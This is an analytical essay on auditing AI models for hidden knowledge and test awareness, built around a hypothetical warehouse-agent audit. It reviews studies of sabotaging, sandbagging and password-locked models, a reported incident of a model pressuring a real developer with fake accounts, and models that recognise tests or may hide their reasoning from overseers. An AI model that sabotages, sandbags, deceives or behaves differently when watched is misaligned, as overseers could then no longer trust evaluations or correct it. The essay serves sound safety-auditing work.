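*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also included harmless models, and its auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. Three of the five sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but had not been trained to evade an audit. Petri tested each model first, and a researcher then read the most suspicious transcripts. Petri's summaries and average scores identified only one saboteur. It had flagged clear examples of sabotage from the other two, but these were hard to find among thousands of transcripts in which even the harmless models behaved oddly.

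### The four studies compared

| Study | Access | Cost | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | weights and training data for three teams, black-box access for one | four teams of people | three of four teams | no harmless model to test |
| Cywiński and colleagues | control of the raw text, or internal activations | one conversation and one to five guesses per trial | over 90% on two of three secrets with a supplied start, less with internal tools | not measured |
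| AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues | chat plus at most one other tool | 25,000 tokens of the agent's writing per run | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | not measured, and wrong guesses carried no penalty |
| Taylor and colleagues | weights, at first without training | 160 person-hours, then 80 | one of two sandbagging models in each phase | three of three harmless models, then two of three |

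The success rates aren't comparable across rows because the secrets and the scoring differ. The last column shows a more serious problem for auditors. If every model in a test has a secret, a tool that always reports one would score perfectly.

### Whether success carries over to ordinary training

If the warehouse agent knows about the cameras, it probably learned about them gradually while learning to deliver pallets. A planted secret usually comes from brief training on one subject, which may leave traces that ordinary learning doesn't.

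Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found traces of the extra training in 33 models with planted secrets. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. This difference often revealed the subject of the extra training. For a model with false beliefs about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary". Compared with an AI investigator that could only chat with the model, one that also saw these results did more than twice as well at naming the general subject and over 30 times as well at naming the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect, though in some cases it also made the secret harder to plant.

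But mixing in unrelated data isn't a dependable remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations, still did far better on some versions than on others. Mixing in unrelated data made the habit harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

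The oracles' success rate dropped most when the researchers planted the habit indirectly, by training a fresh model on the replies of one that already had it. The oracles identified the habit 16.3 percent of the time in these models, compared with 41.1 percent in models trained directly. The rate was 5.6 percent when the first model had learned from pairs of better and worse replies. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easier to read partly because their training texts are unnatural in style, while indirectly trained models learn from text that the first model would normally write. The best results also relied on comparison with the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. All these models had only about a billion parameters, so results may differ for larger ones.

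Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that a set of published models had lost some of their general conversational ability. When the researchers retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most ability. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, it also worked better on the ones that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). Auditors therefore can't correct for planting just by lowering every success rate.

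The best evidence that success on planted secrets carries over to secrets researchers didn't plant comes from Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models often refuse to answer or give false information, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested them on 90 questions with more than 1,500 known facts.

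Three methods most reliably produced true answers: having the model continue raw text outside the chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers, and training it on honesty in unrelated subjects. The first resembles the best tool in AuditBench. No method removed all the falsehoods, but the strongest ones also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Asking the censored model to judge its own answer detected falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored one. Linear probes trained on other subjects were about as accurate and took less compute to run.

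This test is closer to an audit than any of the tests with planted secrets, because the models learned the facts in ordinary training. But developers had trained the models to suppress those facts, and the researchers chose questions that the models sometimes answered correctly. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could recognise a true reply.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also found behaviour in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state. This shows that the agent can find unplanted quirks, but not what share of them it finds.

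The evidence that results on planted secrets carry over is stronger for methods that change how the auditor prompts the model than for those that read its activations. Prompting methods did best on the planted secrets and also worked on the censored models. How well internal tools work depends heavily on how the secret was planted, although the probes' results on censored models are encouraging. Either kind of method can work on a passive model but fail on one prepared for it, as the UK contest showed.

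The warehouse auditor could ask the developer to make 20 copies of the agent, ten with a planted clue about which cameras are off and ten with similar training but no clue. The developer should plant the clue in several ways, and whoever runs the tools shouldn't know which copies have it. If the developer refuses, the auditor can use an open model, but Szablewski and colleagues found that the ranking of planting methods by difficulty sometimes differed between base models. The auditor should also try the tools on something the agent learned in its ordinary work, such as which aisle is busiest on Mondays. If the tools can't find that, then finding no knowledge about the cameras is very weak evidence that the agent has none.

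## An example: does the model know it is being tested?

Researchers have tried most of the methods described so far to find out whether a model knows it is being tested. The answer affects every other behavioural result. For example, a warehouse agent that recognised the simulator could keep to the speed limit in all 30,000 simulated pairs and still break it in the real warehouse.

Auditors have already lost evidence because of this. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo doubted its tests could show much about whether it was aligned, according to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails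 as models grow more capable*. Apollo Research points out that the EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to choose test methods that minimise the risk of deception by the model.

A model that recognises a test may also behave worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that test awareness can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it is in deployment.

### Fixing the claim

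Let τ be the fact "this session is a test". Under the possible-worlds definition, a model knows τ only if no real session could have given it the same input. Hardly any test meets that condition, because a real user can paste in an exam question. The model can't know that a session is real either, since an evaluator can replay a real conversation word for word. As in the lamp example, an auditor who reports only that the model doesn't know τ in this sense leaves out the model's clues, however good they are, so the useful claims are about algorithmic and behavioural knowledge.

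The auditor also has to separate τ from similar facts. In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer outside the test to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then ran the model in simulated copies of the original test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In these runs, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated people who belonged to the evaluation.

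In the July incident, the model believed τ, which was true, and "everyone I can affect here is simulated", which was false. An auditor who recorded only its evaluation awareness would miss the second, more dangerous belief. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The model's reasoning during a task can therefore suggest different beliefs from its answers to direct questions, so an auditor should record both.

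### Asking the model to classify transcripts

The method that takes the least compute is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. One copy of the model produced the transcripts, and another read each one from the beginning and classified it. The transcripts came from about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations and six groups of tests, some for alignment and some for ability.

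The model classified between 98.9 and 100 percent of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of the real conversations. Two of the groups were private to OpenAI, and it identified 98.9 and 99.5 percent of those, so familiarity with published benchmarks can't be the main explanation. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious features of the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

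As in the indicator lamp example, the model was responding to a cue that usually accompanies tests, and the researchers could remove the cue. They took real conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had GPT-5.2 write the next reply. These replays were tests that looked like real use. The model classified 5.12 percent of them as tests, slightly less than the rate for real conversations. GPT-5.2 could therefore recognise nearly every conventional test but couldn't tell replays from real use, so auditors who report that a model can tell when it is being tested have to specify which tests they mean.

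Convincing replays are harder to make when the model uses tools, because somebody has to invent what each tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues had a language model do this for coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A detector then compared the real ending with the simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing gives, once the simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. OpenAI still warns that models are getting better at spotting inconsistencies in simulated tool results, so later models may detect replays that are convincing now.

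Accurate classification is evidence of algorithmic knowledge, but the copy doing the classifying is given a finished transcript and asked whether it shows a test. During a task, the model has seen less, and the question may never come up.

### Why suspicion is not yet knowledge

To find out whether a model considers that it is being tested, researchers count remarks about testing in the reasoning it writes before it acts. AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

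A reader could easily take this to mean that the model knows a test when it sees one. That depends on a second number, which is how often the model has the same suspicion in real sessions. The ratio of the two is the *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(suspicion, given a test) / P(suspicion, given real use).

Multiplying the odds of a test before the suspicion by LR gives the odds after it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the second number is either 60 percent or 5 percent:

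| Suspicion in tests | Suspicion in real use | LR | Chance that a suspicious session is a test, if half of all sessions are | The same, if one in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 60% | 1.6 | 62% | 0.16% |
| 96% | 5% | 19 | 95% | 1.9% |

In the first row, the model often suspects a test during real use, so its suspicion is weak evidence that it is being tested. In the second row, it distinguishes tests from real use well. A model that suspected a test in every session would have an LR of 1, and its suspicion would carry no information, however often it was right. In the first row, the absence of suspicion is more informative than suspicion. The model suspects nothing in 4 percent of tests and 40 percent of real sessions, so an absence of suspicion is ten times as likely in real use as in testing.

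The 96 percent is therefore not enough by itself to show whether the model knows it is being tested, and an unreleased model has few real sessions from which to calculate the second number. Considering that a session *might* be a test is also much weaker than concluding that it is.

### Rates in real use

OpenAI has measured both numbers for some of its own models. Williams and colleagues counted how often GPT-5.2's reasoning contained a statement that the model was in an alignment test. They also counted *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody might grade or oversee the session, whether or not the model thinks it is a test.

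*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) provides a second set of figures. It compares how six models behaved in two settings: a test of whether agents respect warnings, and similar moments in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the rates and says the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

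| What the researchers counted | In tests | In real use | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 answers "test" when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 18–19 |
| GPT-5.2 states that it is in an alignment test: tests for scheming | 26.8% | 0.018% | about 1,500 |
| The same: tests for cheating on tasks | 1.2% | 0.018% | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 metagames: both kinds of alignment test | 62–76% | 0.12% | 520–630 |
| Six models state that they are being evaluated: warnings test | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% | 2.4–18 |

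(The last range is the widest that the published rates allow, because they don't show which test rate belongs with which real-use rate.)

An unprompted remark by GPT-5.2 about being tested was very strong evidence of a test. Even if only one session in 1,000 were a test for scheming, such a remark would make it about 60 percent likely that the session was one. The absence of a remark was only weak evidence that a session was not a test, because GPT-5.2 made no such remark in 73 percent of the tests for scheming. A few dozen errors by the automatic grader would also change the ratio of 1,500 a great deal, because the rate of 0.018 percent represents only about 54 of 299,000 conversations.

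The real programming sessions in the last row produced remarks about evaluation at least 250 times as often as GPT-5.2's ordinary chats did. The models and graders differed, but so did the choice of sessions. Hsu and Arnesen looked for real moments that resembled their test, in which an agent runs into a warning. Such warnings look like tests, so a model would have more reason to suspect it is being tested. If that is right, a likelihood ratio in the hundreds mostly shows that tests don't resemble ordinary chats, and the ratio that matters for an agent is the much smaller one from comparable sessions.

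### What counts of remarks miss

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracked the remarks through the training of OpenAI's o3. During a stretch of training on ability alone, with no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in one rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero on ability tests.

The rate also depended on which scores would block the model's release. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block it, and remarks about being evaluated became more common over the course of training. They did not become more common in a version where scoring *below* the threshold would block release, although the model was told in its instructions in both versions that this was an evaluation. The rate on one test is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even when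 the tests are almost identical.

Comments about being tested are hard to count. o3 came to use words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, and the researchers found these only by reading many transcripts. Changes in style can also change the count. In Anthropic's audit, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more such comments than Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's published safety report), attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

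A falling rate of metagaming is the hardest result for an auditor to interpret. On a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, later training cut o3's metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and its misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

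### Looking inside

A model's internal activations might show that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* applied linear probes and interventions to this question in 2025. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies both methods to six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and uses GPT-5.4 to judge to what extent each model states its awareness. Its probe separates real users' conversations from two sets of questions that measure honesty and truthfulness.

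An auditor who copied this design would have to rule out that the probe was only detecting quiz questions. Benchmark questions differ from users' messages in length, subject and style, so such a probe could separate the two perfectly. Williams and colleagues' transcripts suggest a good check, which is to run the probe on messages from real pupils asking for help with exam questions. A probe for "test" should give these messages low scores, and high scores would mean it is detecting exam questions instead. Even a probe that passes shows only that the information is present, which is not enough for knowledge under any of the three definitions.

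In its automated audits of Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed one direction in the model's activations, which it had found by contrasting tests with ordinary conversation. According to the passage Ivanov quotes, the model then mentioned testing less often and misbehaved moderately more. This is the most direct evidence so far that recognising a test can improve a model's conduct, and it supports a claim of behavioural knowledge better than any count of how often a model mentions testing.

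But "moderately" is too vague for an audit, since it could mean a rise from 1 to 2 percent or from 10 to 15. The auditor would want both rates, and the rates for random directions as a control. The quoted result also concerns "one particular" direction. If Anthropic tried several and this one had the clearest effect, the true effect is probably smaller than the measured one.

The reports on later models leave a similar gap. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 percent of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema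 objects that Anthropic's report gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. This objection is sound, because a model could have chosen to behave better, to behave worse or only to point out that it suspected a test, which Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow. There is also no matching figure for real sessions, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from the 43 percent.

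### Whether the behaviour differs

Under the behavioural definition, the strongest evidence would be a model behaving differently in tests than in matching real sessions. Hsu and Arnesen looked for such a difference and found that, unexpectedly, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae.

Success depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts. The rate was 22.8 percent for models that thought it was about resisting *prompt injection*, where someone plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. A model that believes this has a reason to ignore the warning. The overall rate was 46.1 percent.

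Those figures alone could mean that better models both guess better and behave better. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the agent. Naming the correct purpose raised success substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. This last result is weaker than it looks because the models already said in more than half of the test runs that they were being evaluated, so they often learned nothing new from being told.

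The gap shows that an auditor can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse. It doesn't prove that the models acted on τ, since the real cases matched the test only approximately and may just have been easier. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking models even though it misjudged how often each would succeed.

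Without such experiments, even well-informed observers can disagree about what the same results mean. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in copies of the July incident, and XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

### What an outsider can repeat

The methods need very different kinds of access:

| Method | What it supports | What an outside auditor can do alone |
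|---|---|---|
| Ask for a classification | algorithmic knowledge, when someone asks | repeat it on any model that accepts queries |
| Count remarks in the reasoning | algorithmic knowledge that the model uses unprompted | repeat it on open models; companies usually withhold the raw reasoning of closed ones |
| Probe the activations | presence of the information | repeat it on open models |
| Suppress the representation | behavioural knowledge | repeat it on open models |
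| Compare tests with matching real sessions | behavioural knowledge | repeat it where the client has logs of real use |
| Replay a real session exactly | possible-worlds ignorance | repeat it with public or client logs |

For chatbots, the real sessions can come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them on each of three models to predict how often the models would misbehave after release. These predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations. An outsider could ask for classifications of the same replays. But old conversations may look unusual to a new model, and a model trained on the collection might recognise it.

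Classification takes few queries, but counting remarks can take many. If the rate in real use is 0.018 percent, an auditor needs about 17,000 conversations, by the 3/ε rule, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one remark.

The warehouse auditor is better placed than most auditors because the insurer's client has recordings of real nights. The auditor could show the agent 200 of these and 200 simulated nights, and ask which are tests. If the agent answered "test" for 192 of the simulated nights and 10 of the real ones, the likelihood ratio would be 19, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 35. Clean runs in the simulator would then be poor evidence of how the agent behaves in the building. In that case, the auditor should rebuild the simulated nights from recorded data and ask again before spending the rest of the week on matched pairs.

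## Writing the finding, including claims of ignorance

The insurer hopes to read that the agent cannot tell when a camera is off. The auditor can write this if the wiring shows that nothing the agent receives depends on the cameras. Otherwise, the auditor has only a list of failed attempts to find the knowledge. Such a list cannot prove ignorance, but it can make knowledge improbable. The more likely the attempts were to succeed if the agent did know, the stronger the evidence of ignorance when they fail.

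### What a failed question is worth

Suppose the insurer starts with a 20 percent chance that the agent can tell. When the auditor asks, the agent says it has no information about the cameras. An agent without the knowledge would always answer this way. Suppose an agent with the knowledge would do so 70 percent of the time, either because its training discouraged talk about cameras or because the question didn't elicit what it knows. The odds that the agent can tell then fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, which is a probability of about 15 percent.

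Asking the agent again adds little evidence that it lacks the knowledge, because an agent trained to deny the knowledge will keep denying it. The auditor needs a method that would rarely miss the knowledge if the agent had it.

### Training the agent to answer

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples is usually the best way to test whether a model has an ability it hasn't shown. If a little training brings out an ability too complex to have been learned from those examples, the model already had it.

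Suppose the building cuts the power to each of its 30 cameras for one hour a night, and an electrician drew each camera's hour by lot from eight possibilities. The agent denies knowing the schedule. The auditor trains it on the correct hours for five cameras and then asks about the other 25. The five training examples contain no information about the other cameras, so guessing would get about three right. If the agent gets 23 right, it must have had the schedule already, because the probability of guessing at least that many is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

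The argument is much weaker for a simple fact. If the auditor trains the agent on 20 nights labelled "on" or "off" and it classifies new nights correctly, it may only have learned from those examples that a dark lamp means the camera is off. To check, the auditor can give the same 20 examples to an earlier version of the agent that never worked in a building with such lamps. If that version learns equally fast, the agent's success is no evidence that it knew this before the training.

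A clear success shows that the agent stored the schedule in a form that training on a few examples could make accessible. The finding still needs careful wording, because training changes the agent's procedure and the original agent may have lacked algorithmic knowledge of the schedule.

How strongly a failed fine-tuning attempt suggests ignorance depends on how often fine-tuning works on models with planted secrets. Suppose it reveals the knowledge in nine of ten copies that have it and never appears to find it in copies that don't. A failure then lowers the insurer's estimate of the probability that the model has the knowledge from 20 percent to 2.4 percent. But with only ten such copies tested, the true success rate could be as low as 61 percent, and a failure would then lower the estimate only to 9 percent.

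### Locked abilities

Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this use of fine-tuning in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered an ability fully, and training on one locked task could unlock others, even some with a different password. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each answer, often worked when there were no demonstrations. The researchers warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the ability exceeds what people can do.

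In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made the abilities harder to recover by training the models so that their internal activations are disrupted when the password is missing. Careful prompting still recovered the models' performance on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered their ability to write code. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever the evaluator has the necessary access.

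Neither study shows what would happen with a model that tries to resist training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gives, so it can't help if the model never gives the right one. Training on demonstrations avoids this problem, but the auditor has to know the right answers and train on the right task. In the UK contest on underperformance, the team ran out of time to train one model on the right task.

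### Knowledge that was never there

A developer can also support a claim of ignorance by keeping the information out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text about a hazardous area of biology and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they then tried to teach the models the missing subject, the models strongly resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times as much as models withstood when researchers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. The filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

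With training, a model tends to recover suppressed knowledge quickly, but it has to learn missing knowledge almost from scratch, so the amount of training needed is a useful measurement. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one high-end processor. An auditor with a week could do this if the developer allowed it.

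However, the filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Their ignorance was limited to their weights and would not carry over to a system that can look things up. A warehouse agent trained on no text about cameras may still read about them in tonight's rota. An auditor who relies on training records should also list everything the agent can look up.

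### Wording a claim of ignorance

Unless the auditor can show that the information never reaches the system, a claim of ignorance should take the form "not elicited by these methods within this budget". In the warehouse, "the agent does not know when the camera is off" would become:

> With the indicator lamp disconnected, the auditor tested version 4.1 of the agent over one week on one simulator. Direct questions, matched pairs and fine-tuning on 20 labelled nights elicited no knowledge of the aisle 4 camera's status.

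Unlike the short version, the long version stays true even if somebody later finds a method that works, and another auditor can use it to decide what to try next. But a careless auditor could write it just as truthfully after ten minutes' work, so the finding also needs to state how often the same methods, with the same budget, find knowledge in models known to have it.

Many claims in this field are too vague to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A claim about whether particular methods elicited a particular fact is much narrower, but if it is wrong, others can show that it is.

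### Combining test results

Most audits use several tests, and the auditor has to decide how much they show together. Suppose that matched pairs and a probe both suggest that the agent can tell when the camera is off, and that each result is five times as likely if it can as if it can't. The prior probability is again 20 percent. The rule is:

odds after both = prior odds × LR(pairs) × LR(probe, given the result of the pairs).

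The last term is easy to get wrong. It is 5 only if the tests are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated. If both tests respond to the indicator lamp, and the lamp went dark because its bulb burned out, both will be wrong. In the extreme case, the probe only repeats the result of the matched pairs and adds no evidence.

| Relation between the tests | LR of the probe, given the pairs | Odds after both | Probability that the agent can tell |
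|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 0.25 × 5 × 5 = 6.25 | 86% |
| Partly overlapping | 1.5 | 0.25 × 5 × 1.5 = 1.875 | 65% |
| The probe repeats the pairs | 1 | 0.25 × 5 × 1 = 1.25 | 56% |

The auditor could measure the overlap on planted-secret models by checking how often the probe also raises a false alarm when the matched pairs do, but there are rarely enough models. If the pairs raise a false alarm on one harmless copy in ten, ten harmless copies provide about one case to study. The auditor can instead report the range from 56 to 86 percent, or rerun the probe with the lamp disconnected so that the tests no longer share that cause of error.

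Similar reasoning applies to written arguments about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. (*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) Four considerations support this: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so together they support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. But if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, both its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones could be misleading.

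### How much assurance an audit gives

A reader also needs to know how far the auditor relied on the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

| Level | What the auditor does | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | the best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
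| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and assesses the full range of relevant systems and processes | not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, and can rule out significant deception by the company | not yet feasible |

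The warehouse audit is at AAL-1. The auditor examines one system for a week and trusts the developer to supply the version that the warehouse uses. Proofs that tie each output to committed weights would reduce the need for that trust, but the audit would still not cover how the developer handles cameras in its next product.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding remains valid, and want the finding to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. They would let a company correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. If the public version has to leave things out, the company's board and sometimes a regulator should get the full version.

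Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed a standard way to report such details in *Audit Cards* (2025). An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what resources and access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the evaluation reports the researchers examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the level of access to the model.

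For an audit of knowledge, the card should include at least:

- **Access:** what the auditor could see and change, and what the developer refused.
- **Time:** the hours people spent on the audit, and how many of them came after each kind of access began.
- **Compute:** the queries and processor time for each method, including methods that found nothing.
- **Redactions:** who could remove material or block publication, whether they did, and whether any conclusion depends on what is missing.

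If the auditor leaves out methods that found nothing, a reader can't tell one success in two attempts from one in fifty. It also helps to list public and private evidence separately, as METR (2026) did in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The private evidence included five passages missing from the public version.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

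Anthropic concluded in its August report that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. One of the supporting claims, like the one the insurer wants, is about something the models lack. Anthropic argues that they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing, but acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

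In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This limits how long the conclusion can last, because these models' limited ability is no reassurance about a more capable successor. If the models had been safe because of how Anthropic trained them, the next model might be safe for the same reason.

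The reviewers could not rule out misalignment itself, and judged Anthropic's evidence far from adequate to do so confidently. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious weakness, because a reassuring result would then be about as likely whether the risk was high or low.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, including examples left out of the public version. The examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. On this point, the redactions made the company look better. Readers of a redacted report can't assume that the missing parts would leave their conclusions unchanged.

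METR based its review solely on Anthropic's internal report and describes the review as relatively lightweight. A review that takes all its evidence from a company's own document gives little protection against deception by that company. Anthropic could also have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions. METR was right to disclose the veto even though Anthropic didn't use it, because the public never sees the reviews that companies block.

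METR's other reviews of Anthropic show why a finding should separate the conclusion from the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing response to one question as a "no". An auditor who records an agent's silence as ignorance makes the same mistake. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

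Giving an auditor more access doesn't always let the public see more. METR received extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR explaining that its understanding of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR therefore had little confidence in its current view.

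An auditor should state the terms that applied to the particular audit, since terms for such work are changing and a company's general policy may differ from them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access like that of employees. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. In the November assessment, however, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

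### A finding for the aisle 4 camera

Suppose the warehouse auditor has finished the week. The developer allowed queries and the training of copies on its own premises, but refused access to activations. It also made 20 copies of the agent for checking the methods, ten with a planted clue about the camera and ten without. The finding might read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Can version 4.1 of the agent tell when the aisle 4 camera is off? |
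| Definition | Behavioural knowledge. The agent's route or speed depends on the camera's status in the way that success requires, whether success means following its instructions or speeding without being filmed. |
| Access | Queries, control of the simulator, and fine-tuning of copies. The developer refused access to activations. |
| Methods and budget | One week on one simulator: 800 runs that varied the lamp and the camera separately, 21,000 random on/off pairs, 1,000 pairs with the lamp disconnected, and 4,000 pairs on the 20 copies. Also 200 direct questions, and fine-tuning on 20 labelled nights with the lamp disconnected. |
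| Result with the lamp working | The agent goes round aisle 4 in 21 percent of runs when the lamp is dark and 12 percent when it is lit, whether or not the camera is running. It never broke the speed limit in the 21,000 random pairs, so with 95 percent confidence it does so in fewer than one such pair in 7,000. |
| Result with the lamp disconnected | Not elicited by these methods within this budget. The agent went round the aisle equally often with the camera on and off, to within one percentage point. After fine-tuning, it classified 104 of 200 new nights correctly, about what guessing gives. |
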